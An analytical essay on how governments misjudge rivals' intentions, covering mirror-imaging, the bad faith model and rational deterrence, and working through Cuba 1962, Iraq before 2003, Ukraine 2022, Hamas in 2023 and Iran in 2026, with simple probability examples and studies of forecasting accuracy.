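In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent President Carter a table sorting Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. He left out Soviet weapons, although the build-up then under way would have strengthened his case. After the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter said his opinion of Soviet goals had changed more than at any other time in his presidency. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw the same invasion as an aberration. What Moscow sacrificed by invading cannot explain why only Carter changed his mind. Yarhi-Milo points out that Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier, believed they had reached an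 understanding, and took the invasion as a personal betrayal.

President Reagan also relied on personal impressions. Mikhail Gorbachev's major concessions, including a withdrawal from Afghanistan, influenced him, but he also cited things that required little sacrifice from Gorbachev, such as the warmth of their four summit meetings and exit permits for people whose names Reagan had given him. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, met the Soviet leaders less often, and neither the concessions nor the friendlier relations persuaded him. An intelligence estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall fell warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. Intelligence estimates were partly circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces, then used the forecasts to infer intentions.

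Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938 and thought him "a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. Some of his ministers gave more weight to the promises Hitler had already broken. In April of that year, the Chiefs of Staff had used estimates of German rearmament to calculate that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

The capabilities thesis fits the intelligence services fairly well but the leaders badly. The behaviour thesis fits the leaders better, since invasions and withdrawals did change some minds, but it cannot explain why colleagues drew opposite conclusions from the same event. Yarhi-Milo's own thesis explains both patterns. However, it is based on only three cases, all of democracies watching dictatorships, and in Britain the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the generals had less reason to discuss Hitler's aims.

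She deliberately does not ask who was right, so her study explains more about how officials form beliefs than about why those beliefs are wrong. Personal impressions misled Chamberlain, but Reagan's impression of Gorbachev proved more accurate than his agencies' estimates. A meeting can reveal something about a rival's intentions that a count of missiles cannot, but it also gives a skilled liar a chance to deceive.

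### Mirror-imaging and bad faith

Mirror-imaging means predicting another actor's behavior by assuming that it wants what the observer wants or reasons the same way. Jervis retells a story about Jack Dill, a British officer who loved military exercises. Dill punished an unenthusiastic major by barring him from the remaining exercises. The major was delighted because he had been waiting to go grouse shooting in Scotland.

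Chamberlain may have made the same mistake about Hitler. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, whom Jervis quotes, thought that Chamberlain wanted peace and could not believe that Hitler was fundamentally different. Trevor-Roper blamed Chamberlain's narrow background in business and city politics, but this explanation does not fit the views of many other prominent Britons of the 1930s. Whatever its source, a belief that Hitler also wanted peace would have made his assurances easier to accept.

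The opposite mistake is to assume that a rival is always hostile, whatever it does. This became known as the inherent bad faith model, after the political scientist Ole Holsti described it in a 1962 study of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Dulles explained friendly Soviet actions as signs of weakness or tricks. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, he said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

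A simple calculation shows why such a belief is hard to change. Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival is hostile, and the rival then withdraws some troops. If a friendly rival would do this 60 per cent of the time and a hostile one 10 per cent, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of hostility to 40 per cent. But if the observer thinks a hostile rival would also do it 60 per cent of the time, in order to deceive, the chance stays at 80 per cent, and later concessions interpreted the same way will not lower it either. The observer's mistake is to assume, without checking, that hostile rivals make concessions as readily as friendly ones. Some hostile rivals do deceive, and the calculation itself follows the rules of probability.

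Calling a rival mad can have a similar effect, because an observer who expects the rival to ignore threats and rewards sees little point in negotiating.

Mirror-imaging tends to make governments fail to foresee attacks. State R's neighbour might assume that R would never risk an army for a poor farming district at odds of 30 per cent, because it would not do so itself, and so leave the border thinly defended. Governments that use the bad faith model tend instead to miss chances to settle disputes. If R offers to give up its claim in return for guarantees for a minority in the province, the neighbour assumes a trick and refuses, and both go on paying for armies. As with the needless garrison on the island, the mistake may never be discovered.

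Mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as one does oneself, can make a government too suspicious as well as too trusting. A government that would exploit any concession may expect its rival to do the same. Mirror-imaging can also occur together with the error of seeing a rival as more hostile than it is, as in a security dilemma. For example, a government that deploys missiles for defence may assume that its rival can see they are defensive. When the rival arms in response, the government concludes that the rival is hostile.

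### Is the rational-actor model to blame?

Scholars disagree about what analysts should change after such failures. Some would have analysts keep assuming that the rival is rational but revise the goals and beliefs they attribute to it. The Vietnam case supports this view, as does Sadat's willingness to risk military defeat for political gain in 1973. Others think the assumption of rationality itself misleads analysts.

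In *Rational Deterrence Theory: I Think, Therefore I Deter* (1989) and related work, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that leaders often challenge a rival because they feel trapped by weakness at home or abroad, not because they see an opportunity. Such leaders then persuade themselves that the rival will back down. The R that feared inaction also faced two bad options, but it estimated its chances honestly. Lebow and Stein's leader needs the attack to succeed and so comes to believe that it will. Because his values distort his beliefs, an analyst who estimates the two separately will not foresee the attack. Stronger threats may also fail, because he may explain them away or feel more trapped by them.

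Jervis had doubted in 1968 that wishful thinking was so common, because he thought many apparent examples came from mistaken theories. American officials misjudged the political climate in Cuba in 1961, for instance, perhaps because they believed communist governments were unpopular rather than because they wanted this one to be. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal also objected, in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989), that case studies concentrate on crises, where deterrence has often already failed, so they cannot show how well it usually works. This weakens any claim that rational deterrence generally fails, but it does not refute Lebow and Stein's account of the failures.

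Yarhi-Milo and Laura Resnick Samotin make a broader case against the rational-actor model in a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay on unpredictable dictators. They say the model assumes that leaders search carefully for information and weigh the drawbacks of each option. They argue that people often don't, and that autocrats are especially hard to predict because few officials can stop them or tell them they are wrong. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a small circle that shared his prejudices, and Russian soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade in Kyiv. Yarhi-Milo and Samotin conclude that no model can truly predict a leader's actions. They advise governments to list the mistakes a rival might make and to watch for military preparations, even when an attack looks foolish.

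Part of this disagreement is about definitions. A ruler who hears only from flatterers may search for information very badly and still do what he believes is in his interest, as the optimistic R does. One of the essay's own examples, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, also fits the rival view, because the invasion made more sense to anyone who knew that he saw Kuwaiti oil as the only way to pay his debts.

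Flattery may make dictators easier to predict as a group. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Putin's War and Personalist Authoritarianism*, the political scientist Erica Frantz said that rulers who concentrate power often make unwise choices because they have purged anyone who might tell them the truth. She thought Putin's behaviour was entirely in line with research on such rulers. But she was explaining the invasion of Ukraine after it had happened, and acknowledged that its scale had surprised most of the world. An analyst who knows that a ruler probably gets bad advice still doesn't know which false belief he holds or when he will act on it, but has reason to consider that he may hold a much wider range of beliefs than the evidence would justify.

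Emotions are harder to fit into a forecast. Yarhi-Milo and Samotin note that fear may cause one leader to retreat and another to fight, and may affect the same leader differently at different times. An analyst who adds fear to a model therefore still needs to know which effect it will have.

### Does it help to take the other side's perspective?

Telling officials to imagine a rival's point of view may not help them judge it more accurately. *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), by Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, reports 25 experiments in which people judged, for example, whether someone was lying, whether a smile was genuine, or what their spouse liked. Most people in a preliminary test expected that imagining the other person's perspective would help, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. If anything, accuracy fell slightly overall, while confidence sometimes rose. People relied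 less on their own point of view, but what they replaced it with was no more accurate. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong found in 2011 that people who tried to think themselves into the roles of parties to real conflicts predicted the parties' decisions little better than chance.

Imagining a competitor's thoughts can also make people more selfish. In *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking* (2006), Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman had people act for groups that shared a limited stock of fish. Those who considered the other groups' viewpoints thought a smaller share would be fair for themselves but took more, apparently because they expected the others to be greedy. Considering a rival state's viewpoint could likewise strengthen a government's assumption that the rival is acting in bad faith.

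The results are better in negotiations. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (2008) that people who considered what the other side was thinking were better at finding deals that were not obvious from the opening positions. Concentrating on the other side's feelings helped less and sometimes hurt. The results probably differ from those of the accuracy experiments partly because negotiators can make an offer and learn from the reply.

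Eyal, Steffel and Epley's last experiment supports the same conclusion. People predicted their spouses' opinions more accurately after asking about them, but not after only imagining them. But the participants in all these studies were mostly ordinary people with little at stake, and spouses have far less reason than rival governments to lie about what they want.

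## What do five well-documented cases show?

A government rarely explains its thinking to a rival during a dispute, but its records sometimes come out later. Historians can then compare what it wanted and believed with what observers expected at the time. Archives, captured papers and official inquiries make much of that comparison possible for Cuba in 1962, Iraq before 2003 and the Hamas attack of October 2023. The evidence on Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 comes mostly from Western governments, and very little has come out of Tehran about the war of 2026. The five cases can show how misjudgements happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because all five are famous for having gone badly wrong.

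### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping large quantities of arms to Cuba. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast of Soviet actions there, called a Special National Intelligence Estimate. The analysts recognised that nuclear missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. They still thought Moscow would probably not send any, because that would break with Soviet practice and require Soviet leaders to accept far more risk in relations with the United States than they had before. The first missiles had landed in Cuba more than a week earlier. An American spy plane photographed them on 14 October.

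Sherman Kent, who headed the board that drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He wrote that before the photographs, the analysts had many rumours and refugee reports but very little reliable evidence of missiles. They therefore relied on Soviet leaders' past behaviour and on how a sensible Soviet leader would expect the United States to react. Kent thought this reasoning was sound and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had blundered. He argued that no method would let an analyst predict when a rival was about to make a dramatic mistake. Khrushchev soon had to withdraw the missiles, which suggests that the analysts had understood the risks better than he had.

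This is a reasonable defence of the analysts' view of the gamble, but they had to predict whether Khrushchev would think it was worth taking. Soviet records and memoirs that became available from the late 1980s show why he did. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, visited Cuba and reported that palm trees would help hide the missiles. Khrushchev planned to reveal them after the American elections in November. He expected President Kennedy to put up with them, much as Moscow had put up with American missiles in Turkey. Some of his colleagues, including Anastas Mikoyan, had doubts, so the plan's flaws were visible even in Moscow.

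The analysts had probably also underestimated what Khrushchev stood to gain. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, and the plan for Cuba would have added about 40 launchers. Khrushchev also wanted to prevent another American-backed invasion of Cuba after the Bay of Pigs. Historians disagree about which motive mattered more, but either one made keeping missiles out of Cuba less attractive to him than it seemed to the analysts.

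Even the precedent was weaker than the analysts supposed. As far as they knew, Moscow had never stationed such missiles outside its own borders, but Matthias Uhl and Vladimir Ivkin later found records showing that Soviet forces had briefly kept nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959.

One senior official, CIA director John McCone, did predict the nuclear missiles. He argued in August that Moscow would hardly install advanced anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba unless it had something valuable to protect there. He was reasoning from an expensive step the Soviets had already taken, not from what a cautious leader ought to do. It was a good guess, but his evidence did not prove it, because air defences would also have helped Cuba resist an ordinary invasion, which is how Kent's analysts explained them.

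### Iraq before 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left alone, would probably build a nuclear weapon within the decade. Some of their evidence was technical and some came from informants, including one who turned out to have made up his claims. They also relied heavily on Saddam Hussein's past behavior. He had obstructed United Nations inspectors for years, even though this prolonged economic sanctions that were ruining his country. The agencies assumed that a ruler with nothing to hide would have proved it to get the sanctions lifted.

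Charles Duelfer led the search for the weapons after the American invasion. His 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme the same year. Saddam wanted the sanctions lifted and hoped to revive some weapons programmes afterwards, though Duelfer's team found no written plan to do so. But he also wanted Iran, which he had fought for eight years, to think that Iraq might still be dangerous. He told George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him in prison, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond if he kept the inspectors out.

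Obstruction is weaker evidence of weapons once an analyst accounts for this goal. Suppose she starts with even odds that Iraq has weapons, and thinks an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90 per cent of the time and a disarmed Iraq only 10 per cent. By Bayes' rule, obstruction raises the probability of weapons to 90 per cent. If fear of Iran would lead even a disarmed Iraq to obstruct inspectors 80 per cent of the time, the same obstruction raises the probability to only about 53 per cent.

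Saddam's account as a prisoner needs some caution, because he had reason to present a disaster as a calculated risk. Kevin Woods and colleagues, who studied captured Iraqi records and interviewed former officials for the American military, reported testimony from Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid that partly supports it. Majid said Saddam told senior colleagues that Iraq had no such weapons, but refused to remove all doubt in public because that might encourage Israel to attack.

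Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), which also draws on Iraqi records, challenges the idea that Saddam was deliberately keeping his enemies guessing. Iraq had lied to inspectors in the early 1990s, and its leaders later feared that admitting the full extent of those lies would bring more punishment instead of relief. They also struggled to make subordinates cooperate with inspectors, because officials who had spent years hiding things feared the consequences of disclosure. If she is right, American analysts misjudged Saddam's goals and also misunderstood how Iraq made and carried out decisions, treating a frightened bureaucracy as a single actor with a plan.

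By late 2002 the Iraqi government was trying harder to satisfy the inspectors, but Washington saw this as more deception. Iraqi commanders ordered units to search their camps for leftover chemical agents and containers. American analysts learned of such orders and thought the Iraqis were clearing away evidence before the inspectors arrived. Woods and colleagues concluded that the Iraqis were trying to make sure they complied.

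Saddam misjudged Washington too. In *The Achilles Trap* (2024), the journalist Steve Coll reports that Saddam thought the CIA knew almost everything and assumed it already knew he had no weapons of mass destruction. He therefore took the accusations as a pretext, and would have seen little point in proving what he thought the Americans already knew. He also expected France and Russia to help prevent an invasion, and doubted that American forces would fight their way to Baghdad.

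### Ukraine, 2022

The missing Iraqi weapons made some European officials wary when Washington began to warn, in the autumn of 2021, that Russia might invade Ukraine. American officials said their intelligence services had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and obtained its plans in extraordinary detail. Washington shared much of this with its allies, though it did not always reveal its sources, and anyone could see the Russian build-up in commercial satellite photographs. The United States, Britain and the Baltic states expected a large-scale attack, but France, Germany and Ukraine doubted it. On the day of the invasion, RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* noted that the build-up had been undeniable but could have been either preparation for war or part of a diplomatic war of nerves.

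A British official later contrasted the sceptics' question, "Why would he?", with the British one, "Why wouldn't he?" The sceptics looked for a gain large enough to justify the invasion and did not find one. The British looked for something that would stop Vladimir Putin, and could point out that he had faced only a limited Western response after using force in Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014.

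General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, reportedly told the director of the CIA that there would be no invasion. He was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began. President Volodymyr Zelensky thought the build-up was psychological pressure, but he also had other reasons to play it down, because war scares were damaging the economy and he feared that panic would drive people out of the country. His public calm is therefore weaker evidence of his beliefs than the French and German forecasts are of their services' beliefs. Ukrainian commanders did expect fighting, but mainly in the east, and they thought the Russian forces north of Kyiv were a diversion.

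The French were right that Russia would suffer heavy losses. By August 2023 American officials estimated about 300,000 Russian casualties, including as many as 120,000 dead. But the French seem to have assumed that Putin expected similar losses. A Western intelligence service had obtained Russian estimates that only 10 per cent of Ukrainians would fight and the other 90 per cent would welcome an occupation or reluctantly accept it, according to a Guardian investigation summarised in Ukrainian News' *Russia before invasion believed 90% of Ukrainians would welcome or reluctantly accept*. Russia's preparations fit that expectation. Its forces had supplies for only about four days, and their orders limited bombardment to spare civilian infrastructure. American officials had learned in October 2021 that the Russians thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours.

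Like the optimistic State R, Putin may have attacked because he overrated his chances. So the French government could have been right about how much he wanted Ukraine and still wrong about what he would do.

He may also have wanted it more than the sceptics realised. In a long essay published in July 2021, he claimed that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. By April 2022, when Russian troops had withdrawn from around Kyiv, he knew that Ukrainians would fight, yet he continued the war. His persistence is only partial evidence of how much he valued the prize, because retreating after a failed invasion would have been much more humiliating and dangerous for him than never invading. He preferred a long war to defeat, but he might not have chosen a long war at the start.

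There is therefore stronger evidence that the sceptics misjudged Putin's beliefs than that they misjudged his goals, although they may well have misjudged both. Either explanation is compatible with Mearsheimer and Rosato's view that the invasion was rational.

Washington and London predicted the attack but misjudged its outcome. American analysts thought Kyiv could fall quickly, and Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, then director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that he had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to fight. This mistake may have made the invasion easier to predict, because analysts who expected a quick Russian victory, as Putin did, could more easily see why he would attack. The French were more realistic about how hard conquest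 would be, which led them to a worse forecast of whether he would invade.

Better knowledge of Russian plans probably mattered more than either theory of Putin. The most useful signs were hard to explain as a bluff. Units that had taken part in exercises stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition, and Russia moved blood supplies to the border. A bluffing government can do these things too, but it gains less from preparations its rival may never notice than from a public display of tanks.

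### Hamas in October 2023

In 1973 Egypt surprised Israel by attacking without the long-range aircraft that Israeli military intelligence expected it to wait for. Fifty years later, Israeli officials believed they had deterred Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza. They thought its leader there, Yahya Sinwar, wanted relative quiet so that Hamas could govern and the economy could improve. Israel let thousands of Gazans work in Israel and allowed Qatari money into Gaza, partly to give Hamas something to lose. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages back to Gaza.

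The Israeli army concluded from its own inquiries, published in February 2025, that its intelligence officers had wrongly assumed for years that Hamas did not want a full-scale war and was not preparing for one. They thought the fighting of May 2021 had made Hamas even less willing to risk one. They had obtained versions of Hamas's plan for a mass invasion but considered it unrealistic. The New York Times reported that in July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, and that a superior officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

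The officers misjudged both what Hamas could do and what it wanted, and each mistake made the other harder to notice. People who think an adversary's plan cannot work have little reason to ask whether the adversary means to carry it out, and if they also think the adversary wants quiet, they have little reason to check whether it has become capable of doing so. The night before the attack, Israeli officers noticed unusual activity in Gaza, including the activation of Israeli phone cards, and found innocent explanations for it.

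Israeli soldiers later found minutes of secret meetings that Hamas leaders held between January 2022 and August 2023. The New York Times published details of the minutes in 2024 and reported that the leaders had deliberately avoided major clashes to make Israel think they wanted calm. Hamas would have kept quiet whether it was deterred or preparing a surprise attack, so another quiet month was hardly evidence for either possibility. The Israelis needed to look for things a deterred Hamas would not do, such as holding exercises for seizing Israeli towns.

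Hamas's stated objectives would also have been a better guide than those Israeli officials attributed to it. In December 2022 Sinwar told a rally in Gaza that Hamas would come at Israel in a "roaring flood". But Hamas leaders had made violent speeches for decades, and most of those speeches were not followed by anything on this scale. The officials had good reason to discount another speech by itself, but less reason to discount one combined with a written invasion plan and a matching exercise.

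Hamas had mistaken beliefs of its own. According to the minutes, its leaders had postponed an attack planned for 2022 while they tried to persuade Iran and Hezbollah, an allied armed group in Lebanon, to take part. Hezbollah began firing into Israel the day after Hamas attacked, but did not launch the large assault Hamas had hoped for. An Israeli analyst who assumed that Sinwar expected to fight alone would have underestimated how likely Sinwar thought he was to succeed.

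Even so, the larger mistake was probably about what Sinwar valued. He must have expected massive retaliation against Gaza, with or without help from his allies. A leader whose main aim was to govern the territory in peace would hardly have accepted that risk.

Shin Bet admitted that it had failed to treat the invasion plan as a real threat, but maintained that it had not underestimated Hamas as an enemy. It partly blamed the government's policy of buying quiet, including the Qatari money, some of which it said had reached Hamas's fighters. Supporters of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu rejected this criticism. Since the army and Shin Bet were each investigating themselves, their admissions of failure are more convincing than their attempts to spread the blame.

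### Iran, 2026

In February 2026 the United States gathered warships and aircraft near Iran to force it into a new nuclear agreement. In an interview recorded on 19 February, President Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said Trump was "curious" why the Iranians had not "capitulated" under so much pressure (RFE/RL, *Witkoff Says Trump 'Curious' Why Iran Hasn't 'Capitulated'*). The same day, Trump gave Tehran 10 to 15 days to reach a deal (Oelofse and Ford, 2026, *Trump 'curious' as to why Tehran hasn't 'capitulated'*). The United States and Israel attacked nine days later, on 28 February, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

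Critics of the American approach think Washington misjudged Tehran's values. Dartmouth's *Iran and the chimera of capitulation*, a commentary written shortly before the war, argues that Trump and Witkoff, both from the property business, overlooked ideology, national pride and the regime's wish to survive. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, gives a specific example. Iran said it needed to enrich uranium for research reactors, so Witkoff offered it free fuel. The Iranians refused, calling the offer an assault on their dignity, and Witkoff concluded that all they really wanted was to enrich.

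Like the neighbour's guarantees for the minority in State R's province, this offer was designed to distinguish between two possible goals. But Iran had little reason to trust it. As Davenport points out, Trump had withdrawn from the previous nuclear agreement in 2018, and the United States had joined Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 while talks were under way. Iran had also long described enrichment as a sovereign right. Its refusal was consistent with wanting a bomb, but also with national pride or fear of depending on Washington for fuel.

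Iran made an offer rather than flatly refusing to negotiate. Davenport reports that on 26 February it proposed to stop enriching uranium for several years, then resume at up to 20 per cent under broad international inspection without building up a stockpile. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. She thinks the proposal was not restrictive enough as it stood but was probably an opening offer. The mediator, Oman's foreign minister, saw substantial progress, and the two sides had agreed to hold technical talks on 2 March.

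Tehran may also have believed that giving in would not make it safe. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm and refusing carried a 60 per cent chance of one, for an expected loss of 60. Suppose conceding would itself do 40 units of harm and still leave a 50 per cent chance of attack, for an expected loss of 40 + 50 = 90. Tehran would then refuse. More warships might raise the chance of an attack after a refusal to 80 per cent, but the expected loss from refusing would then be 80, still less than 90. A trustworthy promise that cut the chance of an attack after a deal to 10 per cent would reduce the expected loss from conceding to 50, so Tehran would concede even without the extra warships.

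Dartmouth suggests that Iranian leaders may instead have refused because they thought the United States would retreat if it came under fire, as it did from Lebanon after the 1983 bombings. If so, more convincing threats might have worked. Iran's refusal is consistent with either belief, even though the two imply opposite policies.

Tehran clearly misjudged Washington in at least one respect. Davenport thinks it either overestimated how long Trump would keep negotiating or never received a clear deadline from Witkoff. According to Axios' *Two months, two tracks* (2026), Trump had pursued diplomacy and war in parallel for two months, and disinformation helped leave Iran's leaders exposed. Davenport also thinks Trump had probably decided on war before the last round of talks ended. If so, even a better Iranian offer might not have prevented the attack.

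The Americans then misjudged what the war would do. Trump believed it would start a chain of events leading to the collapse of the Islamic Republic, according to Chatham House's *Trump asked questions of Iran when he did not know the answers* (2026). The regime survived, and by July Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) judged that the war might even have strengthened some of its institutions. The National Intelligence Council had concluded in February that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign would be likely to bring a new government to power, even if the current leaders died, according to a report carried by Fortune (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* argues that American analysts predicted much of what happened but had little influence on the decision to fight.

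Washington was less prepared for Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces one source of the mistake to 2011, when Iran backed down after President Obama secretly warned it not to interfere with the strait. American officials concluded that Iran's leaders would not risk their survival over it. That may have been true in 2011, when leaving the strait open kept them safe. After an attack that had killed Khamenei and aimed to bring down the regime, restraint no longer offered the same protection, so Iran's best choice could have changed without any change in its values.

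Shuker and Milburn (2026) go further in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* and argue that Iran had a strategy its enemies never understood. Iran planned, they say, to survive the first blows through decentralised command, then use economic disruption to outlast its enemies. Iran had certainly prepared for such a war, since it had adopted the command system in 2005. But the claim that the war turned out as Iran had planned relies partly on hindsight. Iran lost its supreme leader, and by July its currency had fallen to record lows. Its leaders may have made the best of a war they had badly wanted to avoid.

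The war has not ended. The two sides agreed on a memorandum in June, but the ceasefire broke down about two weeks later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. On 14 July Trump reimposed a naval blockade on Iran's ports (The Straits Times, *Trump resumes Iran port blockade and threatens strikes on energy targets*, 2026). In November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, said that keeping enriched uranium in the country was still a red line, and Trump said the deal Iran wanted was unacceptable (The Korea Times, *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable*, 2026).

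By 4 December the blockade was still in force and ships around the strait were still under attack. Iran's top security official insisted that the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions, while the White House said the shipping lanes were open and Trump said he no longer needed a deal, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told CNN that the Trump administration still seemed to expect Iran to weaken until it came out "with its hands up" (The National's *US and Iran could still reach deal, says Egyptian Foreign Minister* (2026)). He thought this would not happen because Iran could keep oil prices high.

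Iran has kept its demand on uranium through nine months of war and blockade, which is some evidence that it values enrichment more than Washington assumed. But a government would also do this if it thought its enemy was about to tire, or if it was saving the concession for the end of a negotiation. Deciding between these explanations would require records of what Iranian leaders said to one another, and almost none are public. Most of the inside accounts so far come from American and Israeli officials, who have their own decisions to defend, and Iran's public statements are part of the bargaining.

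### The five cases compared

The last column gives the most likely source of each error. The evidence for these judgments is much better for Cuba and October 2023 than for Iran.

| Case | What observers predicted | Goals they assumed | What later evidence shows | Where the error lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Moscow would probably not send nuclear missiles | Military advantage, but with little appetite for risk | Khrushchev expected to hide the missiles until Kennedy had to accept them, and badly wanted to protect Cuba and narrow the missile gap | Mainly beliefs, partly values |
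| Iraq before 2003 | Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons | Keeping the weapons; without them, Saddam would have put ending sanctions first | Iraq had destroyed its stocks, but feared looking weak and being punished for past lies, and its officials did not cooperate reliably | Values and beliefs, partly choice rule |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted a full-scale invasion; Washington and London expected one, and a quick Russian victory | The sceptics assumed aims too limited to justify a very costly war | Putin expected little resistance and may have wanted Ukraine more than the sceptics thought | The sceptics: mainly beliefs, perhaps values. Washington and London: Ukraine's ability and will to fight |
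| Hamas, October 2023 | Hamas would avoid a full-scale war | Governing Gaza in relative quiet | Hamas was feigning restraint while it prepared an invasion and hoped for help from its allies | Mainly values, along with its capabilities |
| Iran, 2026 | Tehran would give in under pressure, and the regime would collapse if attacked | Avoiding attack mattered more than enrichment | Tehran refused and the regime survived; its private reasoning remains largely unknown | Unsettled: values, beliefs about American promises and staying power, or both |

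## How often do governments get their rivals' goals wrong?

No study appears to have taken a representative set of rivalries and counted how often one government was wrong about the other's goals, though researchers have counted wars, threats and intelligence forecasts. Writers on foreign policy often treat such mistakes as normal. According to The American Conservative's *Why the U.S. Fails to Understand Its Adversaries*, most American politicians and policymakers "routinely misjudge" what adversaries want. The article suggests reasons, including a fear of seeming to sympathise with an enemy, but gives no figures.

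### Famous failures and forgotten successes

A list of famous failures can't show how often governments misread their rivals' goals, because nobody has counted how many assessments governments made in total. Suppose historians know of ten disasters that began with a misreading, and that one misreading in ten ends in disaster. There would then have been about 100 misreadings, which is half of all assessments if governments made 200, but only 5 per cent if they made 2,000.

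Correct judgments of a rival's goals leave little trace. A minister who rightly decides that a neighbour is content with the border does nothing, so historians have little to record. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, notes that historians and political scientists study conflict more than peaceful dealings, so they know little about how well friendly states understand each other. He suspects that routine and outside constraints explain most friendly relations better than accurate perception does. If he is right, a long peace is not evidence that either side has judged the other's goals correctly.

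Deterrence makes it even harder to count these mistakes because, as with the garrison on the island, the absence of an attack does not show whether the rival ever planned one. Even a correct warning can look like a false alarm if it leads State R's neighbour to reinforce the border and R then calls off its attack.

Jervis points out that a government can mispredict a rival by misreading its situation rather than its motives, so some of the famous failures may not be errors about goals. He adds that it is often hard to tell afterwards which happened, and he thinks scholars, like officials, are too quick to assume that a government misread the motives.

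### Right 98 times in 100

Counting correct forecasts of rivals' actions is easier than counting correct judgments of their goals, but it can mislead. Suppose rivals attack in 2 of every 100 crises. An analyst who always predicts no attack is right 98 times but misses both attacks. A second analyst warns of an attack in 12 crises, including the 2 real ones. She is right only 90 times, but she is much more useful. If a surprise attack does 100 units of harm and each set of preparations imposes a burden of 5, the total is 200 for a government that follows the first analyst and 60 for one that follows the second.

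Researchers measure two kinds of accuracy. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If 2 per cent of crises led to an attack, an analyst who put the chance of attack at 2 per cent in every crisis would be perfectly calibrated but would not discriminate at all.

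Even an analyst who did both well might be wrong about goals. State R stays at home if it does not want the province, or if it values the province at 200 but its neighbour's missiles make defeat too damaging to risk. An analyst who confused the two cases would still predict peace correctly while the neighbour kept its missiles, but would predict wrongly once it sold them.

### Who wanted the bomb?

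The closest thing to a direct count is in Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), which examines 199 American assessments of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. The assessments came from National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' joint forecasts, written between 1957 and 1966. Close to 80 per cent matched what the country went on to do. The paper's online appendix shows how much accuracy changed over time.

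| Prediction | Correct, 1957–58 | Correct, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| The country would seek nuclear weapons | 14 of 32 | 43 of 51 |
| The country would not | 7 of 11 | 92 of 105 |

In the 1950s the analysts saw ambitions that their rivals did not have. Only 6 of the 14 predictions they were certain of in 1957–58 came true, compared with 29 of 31 from 1960 on.

Most of the countries assessed were not rivals, so the overall error rate of about a fifth doesn't show how often governments misjudge their rivals' goals. West Germany and Japan account for 40 of the assessments, and Canada for 12. Only about 30 concerned states that Miller classes as American adversaries, chiefly China and the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe. The analysts got more than nine in ten of those right, though the Eastern European cases were probably easy, because none of those countries sought a bomb in that period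 and Moscow is unlikely to have encouraged them to.

Miller also tested whether analysts were especially likely to see nuclear ambitions in adversaries, as one would expect if governments overestimate hostility. After accounting for other differences between countries, he found no clear sign that they were. The sample included so few adversaries that he could easily have missed a moderate bias.

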